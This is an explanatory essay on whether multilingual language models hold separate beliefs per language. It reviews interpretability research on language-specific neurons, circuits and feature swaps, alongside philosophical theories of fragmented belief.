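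Training does little to make a model's English and French predictions agree. It penalises the model for each word it predicts badly, but adds no penalty for predicting one figure in English texts and another in French ones. If French websites had repeated a wrong score for Pollard, the model would make its best predictions by giving the wrong score in French and the right one in English. Several belief states, each formed from texts in one language, would also explain why a model regularly names the local inventor. A single English-leaning state explains this poorly.

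The position does not require everything to be separate. A model could use the same features for Pollard, T20 internationals and a maximum in both languages, and still connect them to 75 through weights that matter only in English and to 119 through weights that matter only in French. Evidence of shared features leaves this open. A defender needs evidence that language-specific processing extends to the part of the computation that settles the figure. (Philosophers have theories of believers divided in this way, which a later section takes up.)

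### Neurons that serve one language

Much of the later search for language-specific processing followed the approach of *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats each unit of a layer's feed-forward network as a neuron, and counts it as active when its value is above zero. Tang and colleagues ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through several models and recorded the fraction of each language's tokens on which each neuron was active. They then computed the entropy of each neuron's fractions, which is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language. They labelled the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific, leaving out those that are rarely active in any language. Harrasse and colleagues later used the same kind of entropy score for transcoder features.

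In the largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters and about 2.3 million neurons, they found some 23,000 language-specific neurons. That total mostly reflects the cut-off, which selects the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy in any model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough. Roughly a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

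The language-specific neurons were concentrated near the first and last layers. The second layer had about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. English had only 836, while every other language had about 5,000 or 6,000.

Tang and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one language at a time by setting their values to zero. The model became much worse at predicting text in that language, but its predictions in the others usually changed little. They also had GPT-4 rate the model's replies to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Switching off the French neurons lowered the average rating in French from 4.19 to 2.50, whereas switching off random neurons gave 4.22. The rating in Spanish also fell, from 3.51 to 2.29, so many of the French neurons are apparently used for Spanish too.

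One of their examples shows what went wrong, which a low rating alone doesn't. They asked the model, in Simplified Chinese, to play a climber on the summit of Everest. Without the neurons for Simplified Chinese, it wrote a jumble of Traditional characters and English phrases, but it kept most of the content, still describing a climber who had reached the summit and was very excited.

Raising the neurons' values had the opposite effect. Llama 2 normally answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40 percent of the time. When the researchers raised the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for that language, the share rose to 99 percent, while the rating for content barely changed (4.16 to 4.28). These neurons strongly affect which language the model writes in, but nothing in the experiment indicates that they change what it claims.

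Tang and colleagues drew an analogy with the language areas of the human brain and proposed that language-specific regions handle vocabulary, grammar and idiom, while regions common to all languages hold knowledge. But they did not test whether any of the 23,000 neurons store facts. Some might, because research they cite locates factual knowledge in feed-forward neurons.

### Language or script

Many neurons that look specific to a language are specific to its script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied the entropy measure to neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They compared, for example, Hindi sentences in their usual Devanagari script with the same sentences in Latin letters. The lists of language-specific neurons for the two versions had little in common,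 although neurons that responded to Hindi regardless of script would appear on both. Across languages with other scripts, the overlap, calculated as in Brinkmann and colleagues' study, was typically below 0.3. Even removing the accents from the Latin version produced a largely new list, and none of the lists resembled the one for English.

Shuffling the words of each sentence made less difference. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap between the lists for normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. A neuron that stays on the list when the sentences no longer make sense is unlikely to be specialised for the claims in them.

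Verma and colleagues conclude that the models never merge their languages into one common code, and that script-specific neurons persist alongside language-neutral ones. They found the same separation in larger models that understood the romanised text well. This slightly supports the case for several belief states, because it counts against a complete merger. But if separate neurons were enough for separate belief states, a model would have one for Hindi in Devanagari, another for Hindi in accented Latin letters and a third for Hindi without the accents. Someone could accept that result, but they would need evidence beyond lists of neurons that the model's answers about the world change with the script. The model's output also depended most on units that stay the same when script or word order changes.

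### Language in every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) found that middle-layer activations carry a great deal of information about the language, even if language-specific neurons are rare there. They studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, using 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Spanish, Portuguese and French translation. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each sentence, then averaged the results over all the sentences in each language to find that language's centre. They measured the cosine distance from every sentence to the three centres.

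At layers 1, 8 and 16, about 99 percent of sentences lay nearest the centre of their own language's cluster. If a layer had no information about language, a sentence and its translations would be about equally close to each centre. The clusters overlapped somewhat more at layer 8 than at layer 16 but remained distinct, and transcripts of TED talks gave the same result.

Martins and Dunn also trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the same kind of averaged activation. At every layer, it scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on a measure that balances false alarms against misses, with a maximum of 1. Script accounts for some of this success. Thai, the only language in the data written in the Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00, while Hindi, which shares the Devanagari script with several other languages, scored 0.74 to 0.77.

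Script can't be the whole explanation, because the model's activations also reflect the language when the words are identical. *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week") is a correct sentence in both Spanish and Portuguese. Martins and Dunn put an unmistakably Portuguese sentence before strings like this one and excluded the added sentence from the average. The activations for the string still moved towards the Portuguese centre.

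These results are compatible with the small number of language-specific neurons in the middle layers, because it takes few neurons to carry a language signal forward. Each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, so a signal from the first layers that marks the text as Portuguese will still be present at layer 8 unless something removes it.

The finding removes one objection to the case for several belief states. A model can have separate belief states for different languages only if information about the language is still present when it produces an answer, and Llama 3.2 1B has that information in every layer. But Martins and Dunn do not claim that the content is also separate. They write that their results do not rule out conceptual information shared across languages in the same layers, and they tested only one small model.

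### Why clusters do not show separate content

A toy model whose activations are two numbers shows how both can be true. The first number represents truth, with +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second represents language, with +2 for English and −2 for French. The middle column of the table lists the four possible activations.

| Sentence | Same code for truth | Reversed code in French |
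|---|---|---|
| True, English | (+1, +2) | (+1, +2) |
| False, English | (−1, +2) | (−1, +2) |
| True, French | (+1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| False, French | (−1, −2) | (+1, −2) |

With equal numbers of true and false sentences, the English centre is (0, +2) and the French centre is (0, −2). In the middle column, a true French sentence is 1 from the French centre and $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1$ from the English centre. The same holds for every other sentence, so 100 percent of sentences are nearest their own language's centre. A true French sentence is also closer to a false French sentence (distance 2) than to its English translation (distance 4). Cosine distance, which Martins and Dunn used, gives the same ranking.

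Yet the first number encodes truth the same way in both languages. A probe trained on only the first number for English sentences would classify every French sentence correctly. The sentences cluster by language only because the second number varies more than the first.

It is also easy to remove the effect of language here. Tang and colleagues used a formula for moving an activation $h$ from language $k$ to language $c$, which subtracts the average $v_k$ for the first language and adds the average $v_c$ for the second:

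$$\hat h = h - v_k + v_c.$$

For a true French sentence, this gives $(1, -2) - (0, -2) + (0, 2) = (1, 2)$, exactly the activation of its English translation. Real activations match only approximately after such a shift. In the largest Llama 2, Tang and colleagues found that the activations of translations were most similar when all were shifted to English.

In the right-hand column, French reverses the code for truth. The four points, the two centres and all the distances from sentences to centres stay the same. A study of clusters would give identical figures for both columns, but the English probe would classify every true French sentence as false. Clustering by language therefore cannot show whether two languages use the same code for truth.

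In both columns the model treats the same sentences as true, and in the right-hand one it only marks them differently in French, so even the reversed code does not amount to several belief states. The model's beliefs would differ between languages if, for example, it used the code of the middle column throughout but placed the claim that Pollard's best score is 119 at (−1, +2) in English and at (+1, −2) in French. It would then treat the claim as true in one language and false in the other. A difference in code between languages is therefore separate from a difference in what the model takes to be true, and clusters are not evidence of either.

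### Circuits that follow the task

Studies of circuits give more direct evidence, because they identify components that the model needs for an answer. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares English and Chinese on two tasks. In the first, the model reads "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Researchers had already found that in GPT-2 some attention heads detect which name is repeated, others suppress that name, and a third group copies the remaining one.

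BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model from 2022, used nearly the same attention heads for the same steps in English and Chinese. How often each head was active correlated at 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the task, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task.

Similar circuits for two languages are poor evidence that a model draws on the same opinions in both, because separate models can also develop them. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which learned from English, and on a Chinese-only model with the same architecture. The two models had developed largely the same procedure, although they share no weights and no belief state. A model could use the same procedure to work out who received the drink whether it had one belief state or several.

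The second task was to complete sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English needs a past-tense ending and Chinese leaves the verb unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2-0.5B, a small 2024 model. Attention heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages. But switching off the last few feed-forward layers reduced the model's accuracy at preferring the English past tense over the present from about 97 to 47 percent. In Chinese, which has no second form to compare, the researchers measured how often the correct verb was the top prediction, and this hardly changed (25 to 24 percent).

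The model has late components that it needs for English but not for Chinese. These components add the verb's ending. In one English example, the model kept the right verb but lost its tense when they were switched off. "Visited" fell one place in the model's predictions, while other forms of "visit" and Chinese words for visiting moved up.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, asked when languages share such components, using verb endings in 29 languages and five families of models. Their prompts asked for the present tense of a verb after a given pronoun. They ran a prompt with one pronoun, say "I", and copied in the output of a single attention head from the run with "she". The score for each head was

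$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{I}}}{\Delta_{\text{she}} - \Delta_{\text{I}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's preference for the ending that goes with "she" over the ending that goes with "I". A head that makes no difference scores 0, and one that restores the whole preference scores 1. The scores for all heads form a map for each language, and Gidi and colleagues measured how strongly the maps of different languages correlate.

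Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, even when they were not closely related. Using a second measure that also works where the verb never changes, the researchers found much less similarity between languages that conjugate, such as Spanish, and languages that do not, such as Chinese. English marks only the third person singular ("she speaks"), and its map was closer to those of the conjugating languages for that form than for "I speak" or "you speak".

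In this example, the model processes "she speaks" in English with components similar to those it uses for Spanish, but relies on them less for "I speak". The division between sets of components therefore does not match the division between languages. If different components meant a different belief state, the model would need two for English alone, which is absurd. The evidence is limited because Gidi and colleagues used artificial prompts, kept only cases that the model got right, and studied attention heads but not feed-forward networks, where Zhang and colleagues found the language-specific part.

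### Whether the separate part is only grammar and wording

A defender of one belief state can reply that language-specific components handle grammar and wording, and that claims about the world lie elsewhere. Most of the evidence so far fits this reply. In Tang and colleagues' example, the model's text about a climber was no longer in Chinese but still included his summit. The neurons that Verma and colleagues studied respond largely to script, and Qwen2 still produced the right verb when it failed to produce the right tense.

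However, the evidence fits partly because of what the researchers chose to study. A search for the circuit behind verb endings will find a circuit that handles verb endings. None of these experiments used a question to which the model gives conflicting answers in different languages. Most of their tasks have the same right answer in every language, and Gidi and colleagues excluded errors altogether. The experiments therefore would not have detected a component that supplies a different fact in French.

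The reply also depends on the assumption that a component's location or usual function shows what it contributes. Many language-specific neurons lie in the last layers, where the model selects words, but this does not show that they affect only wording. In the Pollard case the words are digits, so a late component that raised "119" above "75" only in French would be selecting between two claims about cricket, even if its main function was to produce French. A component that raises *bouddhisme* above *Buddhism* is selecting between two names for the same religion. Both components would be late and active mainly in French, and both would raise the probability of one token, so these properties would not distinguish them.

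So the reply is plausible for the components that researchers have examined, but they haven't tested it on the ones that matter here. Evidence about how models recall facts in different languages is more directly relevant, and is best considered alongside the question of where answers diverge.

### Swapping features during reasoning

Arithmetic is closer to claims about the world than verb endings are, because its answers are true or false. In an ICML workshop paper, *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether features that look the same in two languages can replace each other while a model solves a problem. They gave five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and saved the step-by-step solutions.

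They trained sparse autoencoders that represent each activation by 128 active features. Then they took activations from two languages' solutions to the same problem, at the same number of tokens from the end, and listed the features that were active in both. In the target run they replaced the values of those features with the values from the other language. If $f$ is the original list of feature values, $f'$ the list after the swap and $W_d$ the autoencoder's table of feature directions, the new activation is

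$$h' = h + W_d\,(f' - f),$$

so everything that the languages do not share stays as it was. Finally they measured how much the swap changed the model's probabilities for the next token at the end of the reasoning. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$, where $p$ is the distribution before the swap and $q$ the one after it. It is 0 if nothing changes.

If a feature has the same role in both languages, swapping its value should have little effect. The results varied widely between models and between layers of the same model.

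| Model | Active features that two languages share | Swaps that changed the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 5–13% |

Google's Gemma shares about nine in ten features between languages, more than any other model here. Yet swapping the values of these shared features changed the most likely next token in at least 18 percent of cases, and at one layer in 63 percent. This is partly because sharing more features makes the swap larger. To allow for this, Bogdanov and Huang divided the divergence by the number of features swapped. The result still averaged 0.0138 in the layers with the most sharing, all but one of them Gemma's, compared with 0.0080 in layers with moderate sharing.

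They also trained a second kind of autoencoder that rewards similar features for the same problem in different languages. It made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer of every model, and most of all in Llama. But this did not always make the languages more interchangeable. The swaps became less disruptive, feature for feature, at only 39 of 78 layers: all 25 in the two Qwen models, 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of 16 in Gemma.

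This is some of the best evidence against inferring one belief state from a count of shared features. A feature that is active in both the English and the French run may have a different value in each, and later layers may depend on the difference. At the Gemma layer Bogdanov and Huang checked, shared features from a different problem disrupted the prediction no more than those from the same problem (0.0081 and 0.0088). Such features carry little information about any particular problem, so finding them in both languages is weak evidence of shared conclusions.

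The study is weaker as evidence for several belief states. Llama wrote each solution independently, so its German solution may use different steps from the Chinese one or reach the same step at a different distance from the end. Those differences, rather than separate arithmetic in each language, could explain Llama's 4 to 6 percent. The results for Llama and Phi also depend partly on how the researchers scaled the activations before the swap. The researchers kept only problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages (60 for Llama and 202 for the larger Qwen), so any separate processing led to the same answer in every language.

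Bogdanov and Huang also inspected the most consistently shared features, and found mostly punctuation at the end of an answer, verbs that introduce one ("is", *ist*, *es*) and phrases that begin a step. These features mark the layout of a solution, so a model can share form, and not only content, across languages. It might equally have content that is specific to one language.

### What would count as language-specific content

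Processing specific to one language is language-specific form if it affects only how a model reads or words a claim, and language-specific content if it affects which claim the model treats as true. The case for several belief states requires language-specific content. Researchers could look for it with a few experiments on the Pollard question.

The first is ablation. Switching off the right components should change the French answer from 119 but leave the French fluent. Switching off the same components in the English run should not change the English answer.

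The effect should also extend to related claims in French, such as whether Pollard has ever made a hundred in a T20 international. If only the answer to the original question changes, the components may just link the words of that question to the digits "119".

The result should also hold when the question is paraphrased in French or, for a similar conflict between English and Hindi, when the Hindi question is written in Latin letters. Verma and colleagues' results make this check important, because a component that matters only for Devanagari text may be tied to the script rather than the language.

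A truth direction that works in both languages would allow a more direct test. In the toy model, researchers would compare the first number across languages and ignore the second. If the content were language-specific, the same claim would have a −1 in English and a +1 in French. If researchers could only read truth in French along a different direction, they would have to compare the true-or-false verdicts from the two directions, because the model could encode the same verdicts differently in each language.

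The last experiment changes only the language. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the features that track language in the prompt about the opposite of "small", the answer changed language but kept its meaning. On the Pollard question, the same swap might change the answer from 119 to 75. If it did, the figure would depend on features that only changed the language of the answer in the "small" prompt.

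## Belief divided into fragments

Even if researchers found components that supply 119 only when Claude v2 works in French, they would still have to say what a single system believes if it treats two incompatible figures as true. Philosophers have a theory about people in this position, which David Lewis illustrated in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) with his own beliefs about Princeton. He once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so at least one of these beliefs had to be false.

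In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis did not believe everything. His explanation was that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and that he drew on different fragments in different situations but never on all of them at once. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Lewis counted himself as believing a claim if it was true according to at least one fragment. He therefore believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, since no single fragment contained all three. Once he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

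Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) that the simpler account, in which Lewis had one set of beliefs with a contradiction in it, would not explain how such a person behaves. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points across the street when someone on Nassau Street asks him the way north, and along the track when someone asks him on the train. In each place he acts on a consistent map, but the two maps disagree. A person who thought that Princeton had an impossible layout might instead choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometry. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which a believer has an atlas and steers by different pages at different times.

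Robert Stalnaker, whom Egan considers a founder of the theory along with Lewis, gave the example of a shrewd chess player who can't put strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player, Ron, plays expertly while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their games. Because he does both at once, a rule that assigns one fragment to each situation would not fit him. A description of a fragmented believer must therefore specify which tasks each fragment guides and in what circumstances.

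### Information available for one purpose and not another

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that memory can be like a phone book, where the sorting determines which information is easy to find. A book sorted by name and a book sorted by number contain the same listings, but only the one sorted by number lets a reader quickly find out whose number 545-3899 is. In their example, Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't produce her name when asked who lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo describe him with an access table, which lists the information available to him under each condition, such as being given a name and asked for the apartment.

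An access table can also contain conflicting information. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness to a crime who picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist to draw a fat, beardless one. The table distinguishes her from a witness who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one, whereas the description "she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he had none" would fit both witnesses equally well. Similarly, saying that Claude v2 believes both 75 and 119 does not distinguish it from a model that answers 119 in English and 75 in French.

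The information in a table need not be stored as a sentence. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's analogy of customers who want a book quickly and don't care whether the seller has it in stock or prints it on demand. The analogy suits language models, which compute each answer from their weights when asked.

Lewis and Stalnaker, who founded the theory, held that a person believes a claim if any one of the person's belief states entails it. Elga and Rayo reject this rule. They would ascribe a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with it. If 75 and 119 each belong to a fragment, Claude v2 believes both figures by Lewis's rule, but by Elga and Rayo's standard it may believe neither in the ordinary sense, even though the table describes its state precisely.

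### Language as the index

In these examples the dividing lines are places, questions and kinds of task. Language could divide beliefs in the same way. A model with an English and a French fragment would have the overall state

$$D = \{(F_{\text{en}}, T_{\text{en}}),\ (F_{\text{fr}}, T_{\text{fr}})\},$$

where $F_{\text{en}}$ is a consistent set of claims and $T_{\text{en}}$ is the set of tasks that it guides. For any task in $T_{\text{en}}$, the model answers and reasons as if everything in $F_{\text{en}}$ were true. The two sets of claims can overlap, as Lewis's fragments did.

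| Task | Claims available |
|---|---|
| Answering questions in English | Pollard is a cricketer; his highest T20 international score is 75 |
| Answering questions in French | Pollard is a cricketer; his highest T20 international score is 119 |

The theory needs a more detailed account of which fragment guides which task. If someone asks in English for the score and requests a reply in French, the relevant fragment might depend on the language of the question or on that of the answer. Researchers would have to decide which before running a test, because otherwise either score the model gave would fit the theory.

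Each fragment also needs its own rule for learning. Egan points out that if every fragment took in all new evidence, the divisions between them would tend to disappear. For a language model to stay divided by language, French training text would have to change mainly the French fragment. A fact the model learned from French pages might then be missing when it works in English. This division would be milder than the one in the Pollard case. The model would have no opinion in English, much as Jack has no name to offer, whereas in the table above it has two conflicting opinions.

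### What language-indexed fragments predict

Because a fragment is consistent and guides many answers, a model's answers should fit together within each language. If the French fragment contains 119 as Pollard's best score in T20 internationals, the model should also say in French that he has made a hundred in one, and that his best score beats another player's 90. In English it should deny both. If the 119 is a slip in producing the figure, the related French answers should mostly agree with the English ones. If it is a guess, they should follow no particular pattern. Each question needs a fresh conversation, since a model that has just written "119" can use that reply to keep its later answers consistent.

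Some errors could pass this test. If the French wording made the model confuse Pollard with another batsman, its French answers would be consistent with each other because they would all describe the other man.

Separate fragments should also prevent a model from combining premises learned in different languages. Lewis avoided trouble from his inconsistent beliefs by not reasoning from mixtures of fragments, but anyone who avoids such mixtures also misses conclusions that need a premise from each fragment. Suppose researchers train a model on invented facts. Only English texts report that a painting hangs in a certain museum, and only French texts report which town the museum is in. With strictly separate fragments, the model could not work out in either language which town the painting is in.

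If the model merely makes errors, it should still combine the two facts correctly some of the time. Suppose that, in French, it recalls the fact from the English texts 60 percent of the time and the fact from the French texts 90 percent of the time. If these recall failures are independent and combining the facts is easy, the model should name the right town about 54 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9). A rate near zero would count against this explanation, provided that the model can combine two facts learned in the same language. It would not quite fit a strict division of beliefs by language either, because then the model should be unable to recall the English fact in French even when asked for it directly. If the model could state the fact in French but not reason from it, its beliefs would have to be divided by task as well as by language.

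The hardest prediction to test is that the model will not correct itself when shown both answers. A person who has misspoken usually recognises the right figure. Researchers could show Claude v2 both figures in a French conversation and ask which is correct. If its French answer was an ordinary error, we would expect it to choose 75, the figure it gives in English. Strict fragmentation by language predicts that it would choose 119 when asked in French and 75 when asked in English. But Lewis abandoned his conflicting beliefs as soon as he brought them together, so fragmentation alone does not imply that a believer will fail to correct a conflict. The prediction also requires that a model using one language cannot access the other language's fragment, even when it sees the other figure.

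A correction would be ambiguous too. Egan describes Lucille, who can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but answers "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. He treats her as fragmented by type of question. If Claude v2 chose 75 from a list in French, that would be evidence against a French fragment containing 119, but the model could still be fragmented by type of question, as Lucille is. The researchers would also have to vary the order of the figures and avoid hinting at a preference, because a model may agree with the user.

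### What bilingual people recall

Psychologists have found that language affects what bilingual people remember. In *Language-Dependent Recall of Autobiographical Memories*, Marian and Neisser (2000) gave Russian–English bilinguals prompt words and asked them to recall specific events from their lives. Participants recalled more events from the Russian-speaking part of their lives when interviewed in Russian, and more from the English-speaking part when interviewed in English. In a second experiment, they varied the language of the interview and the language of the prompt words separately, and both affected recall.

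They measured which memories came to mind. Someone who recalls a childhood birthday in Moscow in Russian and a college exam in New York in English has not contradicted themselves, because both events can have happened. A person who doesn't mention the birthday in English may still believe it took place.

*Language Context Guides Memory Content* (Marian and Kaushanskaya, 2007) tested general knowledge rather than memories of life events. Mandarin–English bilinguals answered questions with more than one right answer. One question asked them to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. They were more likely to name the Statue of Liberty when asked in English and a statue of Mao when asked in Mandarin. This resembles a model that names different inventors of the radio in different languages, except that the model's answers conflict, because only one person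 can have been first.

Cued memory is enough to explain these results, since the language of a question reminds people of things they learned or lived through in that language. Elga and Rayo could also put the results in an access table, because their account requires only that different information is available under different conditions. Neither experiment tested whether bilinguals assert in one language what they deny in the other, which is what the Pollard case would require. The experiments make it less surprising that language affects what a model retrieves, but they give little support to conflicting fragments.

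### Whether fragments explain anything

In *Against fragmentation* (2014), Norby argues that philosophers who talk of fragments are usually just redescribing behaviour in figurative terms, not referring to anything psychological. On this view, saying that Claude v2 answers 119 in French because its French fragment contains 119 only repeats that it answers 119 in French. A theorist could also posit a fragment for each of Claude v2's four figures for Pollard, and another for every rewording that changed the answer, so no pattern of answers could count against a theory used this way. Norby also thinks fragments are unlikely to be real parts of the mind. If he is right, they can't be defended as a claim about how the mind is built.

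Egan warns that a theorist who can vary fragments freely could "explain" any behaviour, and he calls the choice of limits an urgent open question. Elga and Rayo respond by restricting the conditions in an access table. The conditions should be fine enough to capture as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic.

Language is a promising index by this standard, because two conditions would cover thousands of questions. Researchers could build the French fragment from some of a model's answers and use it to predict others. If they can correctly predict from the 119 that the model will say in French that Pollard has made a hundred, the fragment does more than restate the original answer. If every related question needs its own entry, Norby is right about this case.

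Elga and Rayo compare their tables to decision theory, which assigns people degrees of belief without saying what in the brain produces them. They likewise do not claim that the rows of a table correspond to parts of a mind, so they can say that two creatures with very different inner workings have the same information. Others want fragments to be real parts of the mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, hold that if the mind processes stored information, a complete account of the mind must address how that storage is structured. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, a chapter in the same volume, warns that the first view may make fragments too insubstantial to explain anything, while the second may make them substantial enough for the evidence to refute.

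In a language model, researchers can look for the mechanism directly. If they found language-specific components that supply 119, "fragment" would refer to a real part of the model. But separate storage is not enough to make beliefs fragmented. Schwarz makes this point about brains in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*. If what people believe depends on the best interpretation of their actions, then beliefs stored in different parts of the brain are fragmented only if the division shows in behaviour.

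To answer Norby, researchers would therefore need to find a component that affects a whole group of related French answers. Such a component would explain why those answers go together, which a list of the answers cannot do.

A model's beliefs could be divided without being stored separately. Lewis allowed that a division might come from how information is stored or how it is used. The same weights might yield 75 or 119 depending on a signal that marks the language, which could divide the model's beliefs as much as two sets of weights would.

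### Whether conflict between fragments is irrational

People who contradict themselves violate a norm of rationality. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that such norms generally don't apply to a model that has only learned to predict text, because its internal states only need to capture the training text, even where that text is false or inconsistent. But developers often train a model further to give truthful answers. Truth can then become the standard for its states, which makes them subject to a norm of consistency as well.

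Hofweber and colleagues apply the norm to a model's overall set of beliefs and do not discuss fragments, but their reason for it also applies to fragmented beliefs. A model that takes the score to be 75 in English and 119 in French has at least one false belief, whether the two claims belong to one fragment or two.

They also propose a way to measure a model's credence in a claim $p$, meaning how strongly it believes $p$:

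$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

$as(p)$ is the probability that the model assents when asked whether $p$, and $ds(p)$ is the probability that it dissents. If it says "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.75. Measuring credences separately in English and French would give each fragment its own set. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a fragmented state of mind in much this way, as a family of credence functions for different conditions. Researchers would need to check that the model isn't just more likely to say *oui* than "yes" regardless of the claim, for instance by also asking about each claim's negation.

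Hofweber and colleagues argue for coherent credences with the Brier score, a measure of inaccuracy. For a single claim it is $(v - cr)^2$, where $v$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. The same score can be used to measure the cost of disagreement between fragments. If the English credence is $x$, the French credence is $y$ and each language counts equally, the average score is

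$$\frac{(v-x)^2 + (v-y)^2}{2} = \left(v - \frac{x+y}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x-y}{2}\right)^2.$$

A single credence halfway between the two would have a score equal to the first term on the right. Suppose the model's credence that Pollard's best is 75 is 0.9 in English and 0.1 in French. Whether the claim is true or false, the fragments' scores average 0.41, while a shared credence of 0.5 would score 0.25. Each fragment may be coherent, but together they are less accurate than the shared credence would be.

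Agreement on the wrong figure would be worse still. If 75 is correct, a model with a credence of 0.1 in that figure in both languages scores 0.81. Egan argues that fragmentation can similarly limit the damage when people form some beliefs unreliably, because it keeps the bad ones from spreading through inference and guiding too much behaviour. A fragmented model that picked up a wrong figure from French pages would not repeat it in English.

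Conflict between fragments also does less harm to reasoning than a contradiction inside one belief state. Egan finds it hard to say how someone would act on a contradiction, whereas conflicting fragments each give usable guidance on their own tasks but haven't been compared with each other. Elga and Rayo (2021) hold that rationality often requires people to think in ways that unify their state of mind, although it doesn't require them to see everything that follows from what they believe. By that standard, a person who has noticed both figures and does nothing about the conflict is more at fault than one who has never compared them.

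Claude v2 could not compare its English and French answers, because the two runs shared no activations. If developers later retrained it to give 75 in both languages, it would not be revising its own beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues regard retraining as a change imposed from outside, although they hold that the resulting beliefs must still be consistent. The conflict is therefore a defect in what the model believes, but not clearly a failure of reasoning.

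The conflict may not even show that the model fails to meet the norm of consistency, because a model that repeats a disagreement between its English and French training texts has learned them well. Hofweber and colleagues therefore suggest testing models trained on text whose consistency researchers control. To test for language-indexed fragments, researchers could train one model on English and French texts that disagree about a set of invented facts, and another on texts that agree. If the second model also gave conflicting answers, disagreement between its training texts could not be the cause.

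## The view that behaviour settles what a system believes

Schwarz's point about brains holds only if the best interpretation of people's actions determines what they believe. Many philosophers think it does. If they are right, research on shared features and language-specific neurons can explain how a model comes to have its beliefs, but it can't settle what those beliefs are.

The best-known version of this view is interpretivism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain that an interpretivist looks for the beliefs and desires that best explain a system's behaviour. On this view, the system desires the goals that its actions promote, and believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. If a commuter wants to catch the 9:05 train and leaves home at 8:50, an interpretivist says she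 believes that the station is less than 15 minutes away, even if no particular state in her head carries that content.

Superficialism about belief is the view that what someone believes depends entirely on readily observed facts, not on deep ones such as brain states or low-level architecture. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, counts Dennett and Davidson as superficialists. Schwitzgebel's own version is a form of dispositionalism that includes dispositions to speak and act, to draw further conclusions, and to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised.

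### Why the inside might not matter

Schwitzgebel imagines two creatures. One is an alien whose internal architecture is as different from ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. The other creature is as similar to us inside as possible, but has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees or to agree with a friend who calls them hideous. Most people would say it lacks the belief. If both judgements are right, he argues, the right internal make-up is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief.

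The same reasoning applies to languages. Suppose now that the English-only and French-only models behind one chat window give matching answers to every question. When a user corrects the English model and then switches to French, the software passes the correction on and the French model answers accordingly. The pair can also combine a premise stated in English with one stated in French. No user could tell the pair from one well-informed bilingual, so a superficialist would say that it has a single set of beliefs, although the two models share no weights or features.

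Conversely, a model that shares its features for Pollard across languages could still answer 75 in English and 119 in French. If its other answers in each language also relied on that language's figure, the model would not have one opinion about the score, despite the shared features. Those features would still be useful evidence, because they make the model's answers to untested questions more likely to agree across languages.

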